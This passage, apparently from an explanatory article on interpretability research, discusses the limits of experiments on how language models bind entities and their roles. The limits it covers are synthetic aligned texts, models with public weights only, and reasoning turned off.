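All of these experiments used text that researchers designed or generated. Qin and colleagues chose single-token names and padded shorter phrases with spaces so that every text had its words in the same places. This alignment allows vectors to be exchanged between texts, but it also means that a person's role and order of introduction can coincide. Dai and colleagues had another language model write more varied versions of their texts, and the grid appeared in 13 different arrangements of the facts. They also found signs of it in those passages from a collection of real documents that resembled their training examples. In ordinary prose, a person may be "the doctor" in one sentence and "she" in the next, and none of these interventions tests whether the same markers connect such mentions.

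The experiments also require access to a model's activations, so the researchers used models with public weights. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen families gave broadly similar results, but this doesn't establish that every language model links entities in the same way. The evidence from editing grammatical roles comes from GPT-OSS alone, because analysing that model took McCoy and colleagues more than 3,000 GPU hours.

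The models in these tests also answered without first writing out their reasoning. For example, Qin and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. They point out that when a model reasons in text, each new token adds vectors that later tokens can use. A model that has written "Carol is Alice's granddaughter" no longer has to combine the two parent-child links when it answers, so it may depend much less on the markers that these interventions change.
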